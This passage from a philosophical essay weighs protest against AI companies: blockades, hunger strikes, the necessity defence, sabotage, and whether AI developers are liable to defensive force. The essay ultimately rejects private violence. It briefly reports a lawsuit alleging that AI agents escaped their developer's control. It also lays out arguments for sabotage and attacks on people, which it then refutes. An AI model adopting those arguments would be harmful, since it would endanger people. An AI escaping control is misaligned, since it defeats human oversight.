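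The condition that the injustice be clear is harder to meet. Rawls had in mind violations of basic liberties that any citizen can recognise, such as denying a minority the vote. He thought disputes that depend on complicated evidence, like many over economic policy, belonged in ordinary politics. The danger from AI seems closer to the second kind. One reply is that the injustice is imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, which is easy to understand. Krueger, the AI safety researcher, said at a press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". But this reply will convince only people who already believe the risk is grave.

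Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's conditions rule out too much. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she defends some uncivil disobedience, meaning "covert, violent, evasive, or offensive" law-breaking that opposes injustice. People who hid escaped slaves, for instance, had to act in secret and had good reason to avoid punishment. Delmas argues that when the law protects a grave injustice, the duty to rescue people in peril can require people to break it. So can the duties that normally give people reason to obey the law, such as the duty to promote justice. In her view, people who break the law for these reasons should still respect others' basic interests and avoid needless harm.

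Delmas's view makes the most difference for an employee who secretly leaks proof that an AI company hid a dangerous test result. Rawls wouldn't call the leak civil disobedience, but it could do more good than a blockade because it would give voters information they need. Delmas's view matters less for Stop AI's blockade, because the protesters acted openly and without violence. The doubts there are about whether OpenAI is committing an injustice and whether chaining its door helps anyone, and a duty of rescue doesn't require people to attempt rescues that can't work.

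### A march and a blockade

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

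The rally was persuasion, because employees could listen or walk past. It may have embarrassed Anthropic, but no company has a right to go public without criticism. The people blocking the entrance used coercion, even if it was mild, because an employee who had heard their arguments and rejected them still couldn't use the door.

People can still use a blockade to persuade. Martin Luther King wrote from Birmingham's jail in 1963 that direct action creates enough tension to make a community that has refused to negotiate face the issue. One useful test is whether the protest would have served its purpose even if the police had cleared it within an hour. If so, the protesters are mainly sending a message, but if they need the door to stay shut until the company gives in, they are trying to force the decision.

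It also matters whom a protest disrupts. In April 2024 protesters against American support for Israel's campaign in Gaza blocked traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. They had brought water and snacks for the delayed motorists. A jury still convicted seven of them of false imprisonment and other misdemeanours, but could not agree on felony conspiracy charges (Davis Vanguard, *San Francisco Jury Hangs on Felony Charges*, 2026). Most of the motorists had no special responsibility for the war. Blocking an AI company's door is easier to defend because it mainly disrupts the company.

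Some protests are more disruptive than a rally but less disruptive than a blockade. In October 2026 members of Pull The Plug, a group of about 300, unfurled a banner and shouted at a London industry dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reproduced an article in which one of them told the reporter that such actions let people "make them feel uncomfortable and get some answers". Interrupting a dinner is rude and puts pressure on the diners, but they can resume once the protesters have gone.

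### Is a hunger strike a threat?

Some activists have gone on hunger strike, which doesn't block anyone's way. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a reply, because his "body was beginning to shut down". In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too.

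The strikers used no force and threatened to harm only themselves. But a strike could also hurt the company, because the public might blame it for a death outside its office. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who began another strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on for more than 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

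Bad press alone is a weak threat, and a company has no right to avoid it. A hunger strike is different because the striker threatens to die if refused, and someone who can't bear that may give in without changing their mind. Gandhi wrote in the 1920s that you should fast only against someone who loves you, to reform them, and never to extort rights. In 1932 he fasted against a British plan to give Dalits, then called untouchables, separate electorates. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, wanted the electorates but gave way, and later called the fast the worst form of coercion.

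A hunger strike can be both an appeal and a threat, and how much it is of each depends a good deal on the demand. A meeting or an honest statement about risk is a small request, and the company can agree to it without harming anyone else. A striker who demands that the company close is asking it to let one person's starvation decide a question that affects millions of people. If that worked, people with opposite causes could do it too.

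Callender made some very large demands, including that Anthropic put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" into lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). But he said he would end his hunger strike if any one of eight conditions were met (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). A strike that its target can easily end is more like an appeal. He also asked Californians to call their governor to request a legislative session on self-improving AI, which is ordinary politics. On the tenth day of his strike, Pho (2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*) described the gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

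Trazzi's demand also addressed the common objection that if one company stops, another will carry on. Hassabis could have agreed to it without putting DeepMind at a disadvantage, whereas Anthropic could reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little.

### The necessity defence

Someone who follows Rawls admits breaking the law and accepts the penalty. A defendant who pleads necessity instead asks the court to excuse the act because it prevented something worse. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The details vary between jurisdictions. In California, for example, the defendant has to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. But courts generally look for four things.

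Necessity requires imminent harm. The hiker may freeze tonight, and California's standard jury instruction requires an emergency. Stop AI's members told KQED that they had a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". In February 2025, though, few people who expected an AI catastrophe thought it was days or weeks away. The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come much earlier than the catastrophe itself, which is a fair moral point, but it stretches the legal meaning of "imminent".

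There must be no adequate legal alternative. A hiker who can reach an open shelter may not break into the cabin. Protesters can nearly always campaign, sue or vote, and American courts usually count those as alternatives even when they have failed so far. The police also offered Stop AI a lawful place to protest a few feet away, where it could have spread its message but not stopped OpenAI's work.

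The defendant must also reasonably expect the act to prevent the harm. Sheltering in the cabin protects someone from the cold, but chaining one door delays a company only until someone cuts the chain. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered protesters who had occupied a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can't excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to, such as a rule against obstruction, to oppose a different policy. California's state courts don't have to follow that ruling on state crimes, but its reasoning is a serious obstacle for anyone who blocks a door in protest.

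Finally, the act must do less harm than it prevents. This is the only requirement that the fear of extinction makes easy to meet, because a brief trespass does far less harm than everyone dying would.

It is difficult for protesters to defend a blockade both on Rawls's terms, as an appeal to fellow citizens, and before a jury, as a direct way to prevent harm. Describing it as a message to the public weakens their claim that it directly prevented harm. They can strengthen that claim by saying they meant to stop the work, but then the blockade looks more like coercion and less like an appeal.

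Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, wanted Altman to testify about the danger, but a court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Stuart Russell did testify, and Kaufmyn was surprised that the jurors convicted her on all four counts after hearing him. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues", which would leave three convictions. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order.

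Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict which element failed, and it isn't a finding that AI is safe. Acquittals are also hard to interpret. In November 2026 a jury cleared five climate activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters in London. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy* (2026) called it a "victory for common sense", but the jurors may simply have doubted the evidence of a conspiracy.

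A climate case in Washington State went better for the defence. In 2016 Ken Ward shut off an oil pipeline there. His first jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. A state appeals court overturned the conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. Ward had offered evidence that decades of lawful campaigning had failed, and the court thought a jury should have been able to weigh it. The court did not decide whether his necessity argument was correct. Shutting off the pipeline also had a more direct effect than blockading an office, because it stopped the oil for a while.

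Defendants also value the defence because it can let them explain their motives to the jury. A British climate protester who went to trial without a lawyer wrote in openDemocracy (2025) that defendants must offer a legal defence if they want the judge to let jurors consider their motives. The protester and several co-defendants argued both self-defence and necessity. Activists who want publicity as much as acquittal may find a few days of expert testimony worthwhile even if they lose.

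### The case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, argued in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that the climate movement should be willing to destroy property. Years of marches and blockades had not stopped companies from building new fossil-fuel equipment, which they would want to run for decades. Malm thought governments should prohibit such equipment and that, while they refused, activists should enforce the prohibition themselves by destroying enough of it to deter investors. He argued that the suffragettes and the anti-apartheid and American civil rights movements all gained from having a militant wing, a claim that social scientists dispute. He accepted that destroying property is a form of violence, but he ruled out violence against people.

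Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, turned the case for environmental sabotage into an argument about defending others:

1. Severe climate change will harm many present and future people.
2. Some companies contribute enormously to it, knowingly and avoidably, and so do wrong.
3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others becomes liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm.
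4. The victims, or people acting for them, have a justification for inflicting that harm.
5. Destroying a company's property can be an effective and proportionate way to stop or slow what it does.

Arridge concludes that sabotaging polluting equipment is justified "pro tanto", meaning that there is a reason in its favour that other considerations may outweigh. Arridge suggests that sabotage could work both by stopping the damaged equipment from polluting and by making the next project a worse investment, because it might be damaged too.

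Arridge did not require sabotage to be the least harmful option that would work. If a victim could stop an attacker with either a hard blow or the tickle of a feather, but had no way of knowing that the attacker was ticklish, Arridge thought the victim may strike, because people may choose a defence that they know about and expect to succeed. On this view, sabotage could be permissible even if a long peaceful campaign would have worked. But the victim has only seconds to act and a blow that is almost sure to succeed, whereas activists have years, know what the peaceful options are, and have no comparable assurance that sabotage will work.

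Other philosophers appeal to fairness. Lai and Lim, cited by Arridge, argue that sabotage can place the burden of a protest on the people most responsible for the harm being protested, whereas a road blockade burdens everybody else. That is an advantage over the Golden Gate Bridge blockade, as long as the sabotage damages only what the saboteur intends.

### The objections to sabotage

Arridge accepted that an attacker's liability to harm doesn't permit anyone to injure a bystander badly, but thought careful planning could keep the risk acceptable. However, the saboteur alone judges whether the planning is careful enough, before bystanders know they are at risk.

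Sabotage can also provoke the state to escalate, including against people who damaged nothing. In Britain, the government banned the group Palestine Action under anti-terrorism law after activists broke into an air force base in June 2025. The group's lawyer told the Supreme Court in November 2026 that it was the first organisation the government had banned solely for serious property damage, and that only three of its 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism. The government's lawyer replied that serious property damage can be terrorism even without violence against people, according to The Times of Israel's *Dozens arrested outside London Supreme Court hearing over Palestine Action*. Supporting the group is now punishable by up to 14 years in prison. According to Amnesty International's *UK* (2026), police have arrested more than 4,000 people for peaceful protest in the case, and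 a ruling was expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

A third objection is that saboteurs don't answer to the people they affect. Kaufmyn had to explain herself to twelve jurors, but someone who damages a pipeline in secret makes a decision for everyone who relies on it without having to explain it to them. Arridge considered whether oil prices might rise and hurt the poorest, and suggested that a far greater benefit to countless generations might outweigh this temporary harm. The same reasoning from enormous numbers can justify almost anything, and Arridge had earlier called consequentialist reasoning "woefully insufficient" on its own. The poorest would also have had no say in whether to make the sacrifice.

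### From emissions to AI

The argument for sabotage works better for emissions than for AI. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided slightly reduces warming. When a pipeline closes, other producers sell more and cancel some of the gain, but part of it usually lasts. The existential danger from AI depends mainly on what the most capable system can do and whether anyone can control it. If saboteurs damaged a data centre, the company could train its model elsewhere or a rival could build a similar one, leaving the danger about as great as before. Customers with no part in the project might also lose services they depend on.

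Arridge's second mechanism, scaring off investors, also looks weak here. AFP's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading. Investors who expect profits on that scale can pay for guards, insurance and repairs. Sabotage might also make companies more secretive about where they work, which would make it harder for future inspectors to monitor them.

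A delay could still matter if a law were about to take effect and developers were racing to finish first. But it would have to affect every serious developer, and an attack at that moment might make supporters abandon the law. The argument also assumes that AI companies are culpable aggressors, which is harder to defend than the same claim about oil companies, whose products cause warming when people use them as intended.

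### Are the legal channels closed?

Malm and Stop AI both rely on the claim that lawful politics has failed or is too slow. That was a reasonable complaint when Kaufmyn sat down outside OpenAI. California's governor had vetoed a major AI safety bill five months earlier, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI one month earlier.

The record since then is better. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget-bill measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. California passed an AI safety law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed one in December. In April 2026 Maine's House voted to block most new data centres, and in November voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them.

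People have also gone to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)). In the same month four advocacy groups sued five AI companies and asked a judge to order them to change their conduct (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). People who blockade a company also try to force it to change its conduct, but without a court order.

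None of these laws stops a company from training a more capable model, and in the autumn of 2026 Trump still wanted AI companies to "self-police". The companies face tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, according to Africanews' *US* (2026). Legal channels are open to people who want a halt, but have not yet produced one. Rawls may have considered that enough to justify civil disobedience, since he didn't expect protesters to exhaust every legal method if the majority had shown itself unmoved. But the American majority is much harder to call unmoved after the 2026 elections than it was at the time of Kaufmyn's protest.

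Lawful methods may still be too slow. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told AFP that very dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027. If he is right, a law that takes three years to pass will come too late. But this favors unlawful methods only if they are faster, and nobody has shown that chaining a door or damaging a building would work sooner. Coxon concluded that only political action would slow the companies down. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that Stop AI was turning its attention to City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". By November, though, some of its members were back at a company's door.

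## Does building dangerous AI make someone liable to defensive force?

Arridge's case for sabotaging pipelines relied on a principle about people: those who culpably threaten others with serious harm lose some of their own protection against harm. If the principle covers an oil company's equipment, someone may ask why it shouldn't cover the people who build dangerous AI. The argument would go like this:

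1. People may use force, even lethal force if nothing less will work, against someone who wrongfully threatens to kill them.
2. AI developers, by their own account, expose everyone to a risk of death.
3. So people may use force against AI developers.

The argument deserves a serious answer because nearly everyone except pacifists accepts its first premise. It claims that the developers no longer have a right against defensive force, so it doesn't need threshold deontology's view that rights give way when enough is at stake. It also doesn't rely on consequentialism or on the interests of future people.

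The second premise has some support. On 23 September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* quoted one as saying that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", and the other as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". But both men were asking governments for safeguards, and neither said that he expected his products to kill anyone. The argument also moves from the claim that developers expose people to a risk to the claim that they threaten to kill them, and most of its problems start with that step.

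### What makes someone liable

Philosophers recognise two main justifications for harming people without their consent, lesser evil and liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates each with a case. In the first, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people, and it kills a workman on a side track. The bystander has a lesser-evil justification, like Walzer's politician, so the workman keeps his right to life and his family has a claim to compensation. In the second, a jealous man is trying to murder someone, who can survive only by killing him. Killing the attacker isn't a lesser evil, because one person dies either way. But he is liable to defensive harm, so he has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no right to fight back.

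A lesser-evil justification for attacking developers would be the familiar weighing of ends against means. The argument from liability adds something new only if it shows that developers are like the jealous attacker.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable, and they often test their theories on a careful driver who loses control of her well-maintained car through no fault of her own. A pedestrian can survive only by blowing up the car with her in it. Kimberly Ferzan thinks that only blameworthy people are liable, so the driver isn't. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that anyone who would otherwise violate the victim's rights is liable, even someone the wind has blown down a well who will land on the victim. Jeff McMahan takes a middle position. He thinks the driver is liable because she chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk, which makes it fairer for her to be harmed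 than for the pedestrian to be.

McMahan's theory suits the argument about AI best because it bases liability on knowingly choosing a risky activity, as AI developers do. But it needs a way to exclude people whose actions are dangerous only by a freak chance, such as a man who makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has wired his phone to a bomb. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, suggests that an activity counts as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while taking certain precautions, a test that training a very powerful AI model surely meets.

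But a person can be liable to some harm without being liable to death. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls the driver a "minimally responsible threatener", someone who bears a little responsibility for a wrongful threat but no blame. He argues that the less responsible a person is, the less harm she is liable to, so the driver is liable to serious injury but not to death. The pedestrian may still kill her if nothing less will work, but only as the lesser evil, because the pedestrian is liable to no harm at all.

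Bazargan replies to critics who say that people who behaved properly should owe nothing. He uses a case like the hiker's, in which the intruder acts rightly but still owes the cabin's owner for the window. A well-meaning AI developer could likewise owe a good deal to the people he endangers. But if Bazargan is right, the developer isn't liable to lethal force, and killing him could be justified as the lesser evil only if his death actually saved someone.

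### An engineer, an executive and an investor

Suppose a company is training a system that might escape human control in a few years. An engineer makes the training more efficient, an executive approves the project, and an investor pays for the computers.

Executives are the most responsible, because they see the internal warnings and can stop the work. An executive who hid a test result showing grave danger would be culpable on any of these theories and would deserve prosecution. An engineer may know one component very well and little about the rest of the system, and can resign but can't halt the project. Many investors know no more than a newspaper reader does. Investors also include people whose pension funds hold the shares, and a theory that made them liable to force would be absurd.

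Developers' beliefs also matter. Many think careful companies must stay in the lead or careless ones will take it. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quoted one company head's promise to "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. If such a developer is right, he is reducing the danger, and killing him would leave everybody less safe. If he is wrong but reasonable, he has an excuse like the driver's. If he believes it mainly because it pays well, the excuse is weak. The head of a rival company weakened it further by telling the Council that companies weren't necessarily locked into a race and had slowed down on their own before, as Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported. That counts against an executive more than against an engineer, who doesn't set the pace. An outsider can rarely tell which of these beliefs a particular person holds, or whether a nearby colleague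 works on catching dangerous AI behaviour.

Any disaster would also depend on other people's choices. Colleagues have to finish the system and somebody has to release it, while testers, directors and regulators have chances to stop it. Some philosophers hold that only the person who directly poses a threat is liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this view, in which one person makes arrows, another poisons them and a third shoots them at the victim. The helpers seem as liable as the archer. Contributing only a tiny share of the harm isn't always a defence either. If 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath so that a murderer can drown someone, it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them to escape, even though 100 litres would have been enough.

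So an engineer can't escape all responsibility by saying that he wrote only a small part of the code. But the people with the arrows and the water knew they were helping with a murder, and stopping one of them saved the victim. The investor is more like a civilian whose taxes support an unjust war, and several writers, including McMahan, think such contributions are too slight to make anyone liable to lethal force.

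### Small chances of great harm

The argument's supporters can reply that the risk is enormous even when each person's share of it is small. Suppose a drive to the cinema has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a particular pedestrian, and an AI project to which 10,000 people contribute equally has a one per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people.

| | Driver | AI project | One of its 10,000 contributors |
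|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Added risk of death for each | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 0.00001 | 80 million | 8,000 |

The project is far worse than the drive by either measure. It exposes each person to a thousand times the pedestrian's risk, and its expected death toll is 8 trillion times as high. For a single contributor, the two measures conflict. She adds a tenth as much risk to each person's life as the driver adds to the pedestrian's, but she adds 8,000 expected deaths. Someone like Curran, who doubts that tiny risks to many people add up to one large claim, will object to her contribution much less than someone who multiplies the risk by the number of people exposed would. The figure of 8,000 also depends on nobody replacing her if she left.

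People tolerate the risks of driving for reasons that mostly don't apply to the AI project. Pedestrians benefit from driving too, because they use buses and get deliveries. Drivers have licences and insurance, and a victim's family can claim compensation. Nobody licensed the project to take a one per cent risk with everyone's life, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. If the one per cent estimate is right, the project gravely wrongs people even if no catastrophe happens.

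It doesn't follow that people may attack whoever imposes the risk. The pedestrian may blow up a car that is about to hit her, but she may not shoot the driver before he sets out because the trip has a tiny chance of killing her. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, discusses a drunk driver who narrowly misses a man on the pavement without the man ever noticing. Some philosophers think that the risk itself harmed him. If they are right, AI developers may be harming everybody already. But exposure to a risk is a much smaller harm than death, so the proportionate response is also smaller, as when drunk drivers lose their licences or, in some cases, go to prison.

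A low probability of catastrophe, however, doesn't by itself exempt a developer from liability to defensive force. If a man holds a revolver with one bullet in its hundred chambers to a stranger's head and starts to squeeze the trigger, the risk is also one per cent, and most people would let the stranger use lethal force if nothing else would stop him. But the gunman differs from an AI engineer in that he is acting at that moment, he has no decent reason to, and stopping him removes the danger.

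### Would force avert the threat?

Defensive force has to be proportionate, so nobody may kill an attacker to avoid a slap. If harming a liable person saved 8 billion lives, the harm would easily be proportionate. Harm to a security guard, a cleaner or a developer's children needs a separate justification, because they aren't liable to defensive force.

Force must also be necessary, which usually means that no less harmful option would work. This depends partly on each option's chance of success. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance, killing may be necessary. If breaking the attacker's arm has a 70% chance, killing may not be necessary.

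Philosophers disagree about whether harm must be necessary for someone to be liable to it. In one example, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a gun and a parachute. Shooting the gunman would be wrong, because the victim could jump. Internalists such as McMahan conclude that the gunman isn't liable at all, which oddly implies that he might be entitled to defend himself if the victim shoots. Externalists say that he is liable because of what he has done, and that shooting him is wrong for some other reason. Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University, has set out an intermediate view, on which someone can be liable to defensive harm even if a less harmful defence is available, but only if the harm is a way to avert the threat. Killing a poisoner after the victim has swallowed a fatal dose, for example, isn't defence, because it can't save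 the victim.

An attack on an AI developer fails even this weaker condition, because the company would replace a dead engineer or executive, and other investors would buy any shares sold. Even a strict externalist, who might think a culpable developer liable to pointless harm, would call the attack wrong because it was unnecessary.

Even a month's delay would matter, since it would give 8 billion people another month of life, but one death would hardly slow the company, let alone its rivals. Violence may even increase the danger, as *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues.

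A person in despair might instead appeal to cases of hopeless resistance. A man surrounded by killers will die whatever he does, and many people think he is still permitted to shoot one of them, to defend his honour or to protest. But his killers certainly mean to murder him, and no help is coming. AI development is different because nobody knows that AI will kill everyone, its developers aren't trying to make that happen, and people can protest without hurting anybody.

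Lawful options remain. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, reported that Britain's foreign secretary wanted a single set of global standards, while the White House science adviser rejected any new global body to constrain AI. That refusal is a serious obstacle, but a later government could take a different position. According to Lawfare, developers already owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, so people injured by a company's negligence can sue it. Nobody could sue after an extinction, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand.

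The remaining condition is that the threat must be imminent. In 1989 North Carolina's highest court rejected a self-defence claim from Judy Norman, who had shot her husband in his sleep after years of appalling abuse, because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. Many people find that harsh. One view is that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary, because a distant threat usually leaves time for a less harmful response. Another is that people who haven't yet attacked can still change their minds, and others should let them. The first view allows force against a threat that isn't imminent if waiting would be fatal, but the force must still be shown to be necessary, and an attack on a developer isn't necessary.

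### Facts and principles

Some of these failures depend on facts that could change. Replacements might run out, the courts might close, or one machine might become the only one that matters. Anyone who relied on those facts alone would have to reconsider whenever they changed.

Other objections are matters of principle. Exposing someone to a risk isn't the same as attacking them, and a person with a reasonable excuse isn't liable to be killed merely because the stakes are high. A private person, however well informed, also has no authority to settle a disputed question for everyone by force.

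Whether someone may use force against AI developers depends partly on the wishes of the people he claims to defend. Many philosophers think that a defender may not act for people who refuse his help. But a majority can't veto the rescue of a minority. If a man is beating his five adult children and only one wants help, a neighbour may still step in. However, Jonathan Parry argues that if the rescue would kill a bystander, and only saving all five could justify that death, the rescuer can't count the children who refuse. So an attacker who endangers a guard can't count all 8 billion people as beneficiaries, because a great many of them would refuse his help.

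### The killing of abortion providers

The form of this argument is easier to judge in a case where the belief behind it is different. In July 1994 Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, shot dead a doctor and the doctor's volunteer escort outside an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida, and wounded the escort's wife. He had earlier circulated a statement that people may defend an unborn child with any force they may use to defend a born one. He never repented, and Florida executed him in 2003.

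If Hill's belief about the unborn had been true, his case would have met the conditions better than an attack on an AI developer does. The deaths he expected were near certain and hours away, and the doctor would have caused them directly. The Constitution, as the courts then read it, protected abortion, so legislators couldn't ban it. Yudkowsky also points out in *Only law can prevent extinction* that someone who opposes abortion can count each one prevented as a success, whereas stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity.

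Yet nearly everyone condemned Hill, including the main anti-abortion organisations. People who don't regard a fetus as a person can say that the doctor was threatening nobody. Those who share Hill's belief need other reasons to condemn him, and the ones they give also apply to AI. They say that doctors and patients sincerely think they are doing nothing wrong, and that in a country with courts and elections nobody may enforce a contested moral view by killing. Hill was also wrong to think that lawful politics was hopeless, since the Supreme Court removed the constitutional protection for abortion in 2022, after decades of campaigning.

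The analogy with abortion is imperfect because that dispute is largely moral, while the dispute over AI is largely about what will happen. Events could one day prove the people worried about AI right, but that possibility doesn't give anyone better evidence now.

### If the belief is true

A rule that anyone convinced of a coming catastrophe may kill to prevent it would permit what Hill did. It would also permit a man who thinks a vaccine is mass poisoning to shoot nurses, and someone who thinks delaying AI will deprive millions of patients of cures to attack the people campaigning for a pause. Guards would be entitled to shoot back, and everyone involved would believe they were acting in defense.

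Limiting the rule to people who are right doesn't help, because people who are wrong feel just as sure and would follow it too. An attacker who is wrong can also become liable to defensive force himself. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan describes a resident who mistakes an innocent caller for the caller's murderous twin and aims a gun at him. McMahan concludes that the resident becomes liable to lethal force, even though the mistake is reasonable. Someone who attacks a harmless developer by mistake is in the same position and has less excuse.

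The truth of the belief that AI will probably kill everyone makes some difference. Most people would accept force as ordinary defence against someone about to start a machine that he knew would kill everyone within the hour, if nobody could reach the police. But the belief could be true without putting any engineer, executive or investor in that position, since the system might be years away and others would still carry on the work. If the fear is well founded, governments have a much stronger reason to act, but an individual who attacks is still unlikely to prevent anything.

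### Defending people who don't exist yet

Most theories of liability require the liable person to threaten to wrong someone. If AI causes extinction, future generations will never exist, so extinction seems to wrong none of them. Under these theories, the threat to future generations therefore does not seem to make anyone liable to defensive force.

Bowen and Goodrich's *In defense of no one* (2025) rejects that requirement. They imagine Alma, who wrongly chooses to deplete natural resources. Her choice makes life slightly better for a century, but people several centuries later have much worse lives, though still worth living. As with Hiroko's child, those people would not otherwise have existed, so she wrongs none of them. Bowen and Goodrich still think she would have no complaint if someone harmed her to some degree to prevent the depletion. They also think that if someone threw a bomb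 to prevent it, and the bomb had to injure either Alma or an uninvolved woman, the thrower should let it injure Alma. So they think people can be liable for acting impermissibly even if doing so wrongs nobody.

Even if that is right, it does little to justify an attack. Alma's choice leads to worse lives, but extinction would prevent future lives altogether, so an attacker would also have to show that it is gravely wrong to prevent happy people from coming into existence. Counting future people neither makes an attack more likely to work nor removes the gentler options. Future people also can't refuse the attacker's help or contradict him when he claims to speak for them.

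## Why do most people who expect catastrophe reject private violence?

Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that its members ought to be violent, given what they believe. After the attack on Altman's home, Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* claimed that people who expect extinction have an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". The article accepted that their condemnations of the attack sounded sincere, but asked what they would do if campaigning failed, democracy proved too slow and the companies kept releasing models. It complained that no prominent figure in the movement had answered.

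Nobody seems to have polled people who expect catastrophe on their views about violence. But PauseAI, Stop AI and Yudkowsky all condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky published a long answer to the challenge within days.

The size of a disaster can justify an extreme response only if the response makes the disaster less likely. The challenge overlooks this when it assumes that a worse disaster permits a more extreme response. Yudkowsky compared the would-be attacker to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas a company that trains advanced models does contribute to AI progress. A closer comparison would be a parent who blames pollution for the cancer and burns down one of the town's factories. Even if the factory did some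 harm, burning it down won't cure the child.

A very high estimate of the danger doesn't automatically favour desperate acts, though some critics argue that a person who is certain of doom has nothing to lose by trying anything. If doom is certain, violence can't prevent it either, and anyone less than certain must have some idea of how people might survive, so they have to consider whether violence could close off one of the few ways out. Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, of which four percentage points depend on an international agreement to halt development and one on luck. If an attack causes a delay that adds 0.1 points but also makes the agreement a tenth less likely, which subtracts 0.4 points, the chance of survival falls from 5% to 4.7%.

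### Who would carry on the work?

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. A city or country that drives out its AI companies therefore gains no safety, because somebody could train the same system in Iceland. A ban has to hold wherever people can build the system.

He then argues that no single person, company or site is essential. If the head of a leading laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else. If the owners closed it, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, others would buy its unneeded chips, because Nvidia, the main supplier, can already sell every chip it makes. There is plenty of land for new data centres. If one researcher failed to make a discovery, another would probably make it a few months later.

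Yudkowsky argued that stopping 5% of the research wouldn't even give humanity 5% more time, let alone save 5% of humanity, because a project's speed isn't proportional to the number of people working on it in parallel. He concluded that only law that applies everywhere and is backed by states could prevent the catastrophe.

An episode at OpenAI supports part of this argument. In November 2023 the board voted to dismiss the company's chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. He was reinstated within five days. If the board had held out, much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft. The episode also suggests that leaders aren't perfectly replaceable, since the staff clearly thought he mattered a good deal.

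A successor may take months to learn the job, and a few researchers have skills that are hard to find. But the effect of removing someone also depends on how the replacement differs from them, and the replacement may be better or worse. After an attack, a board might well replace a cautious executive with a more combative one.

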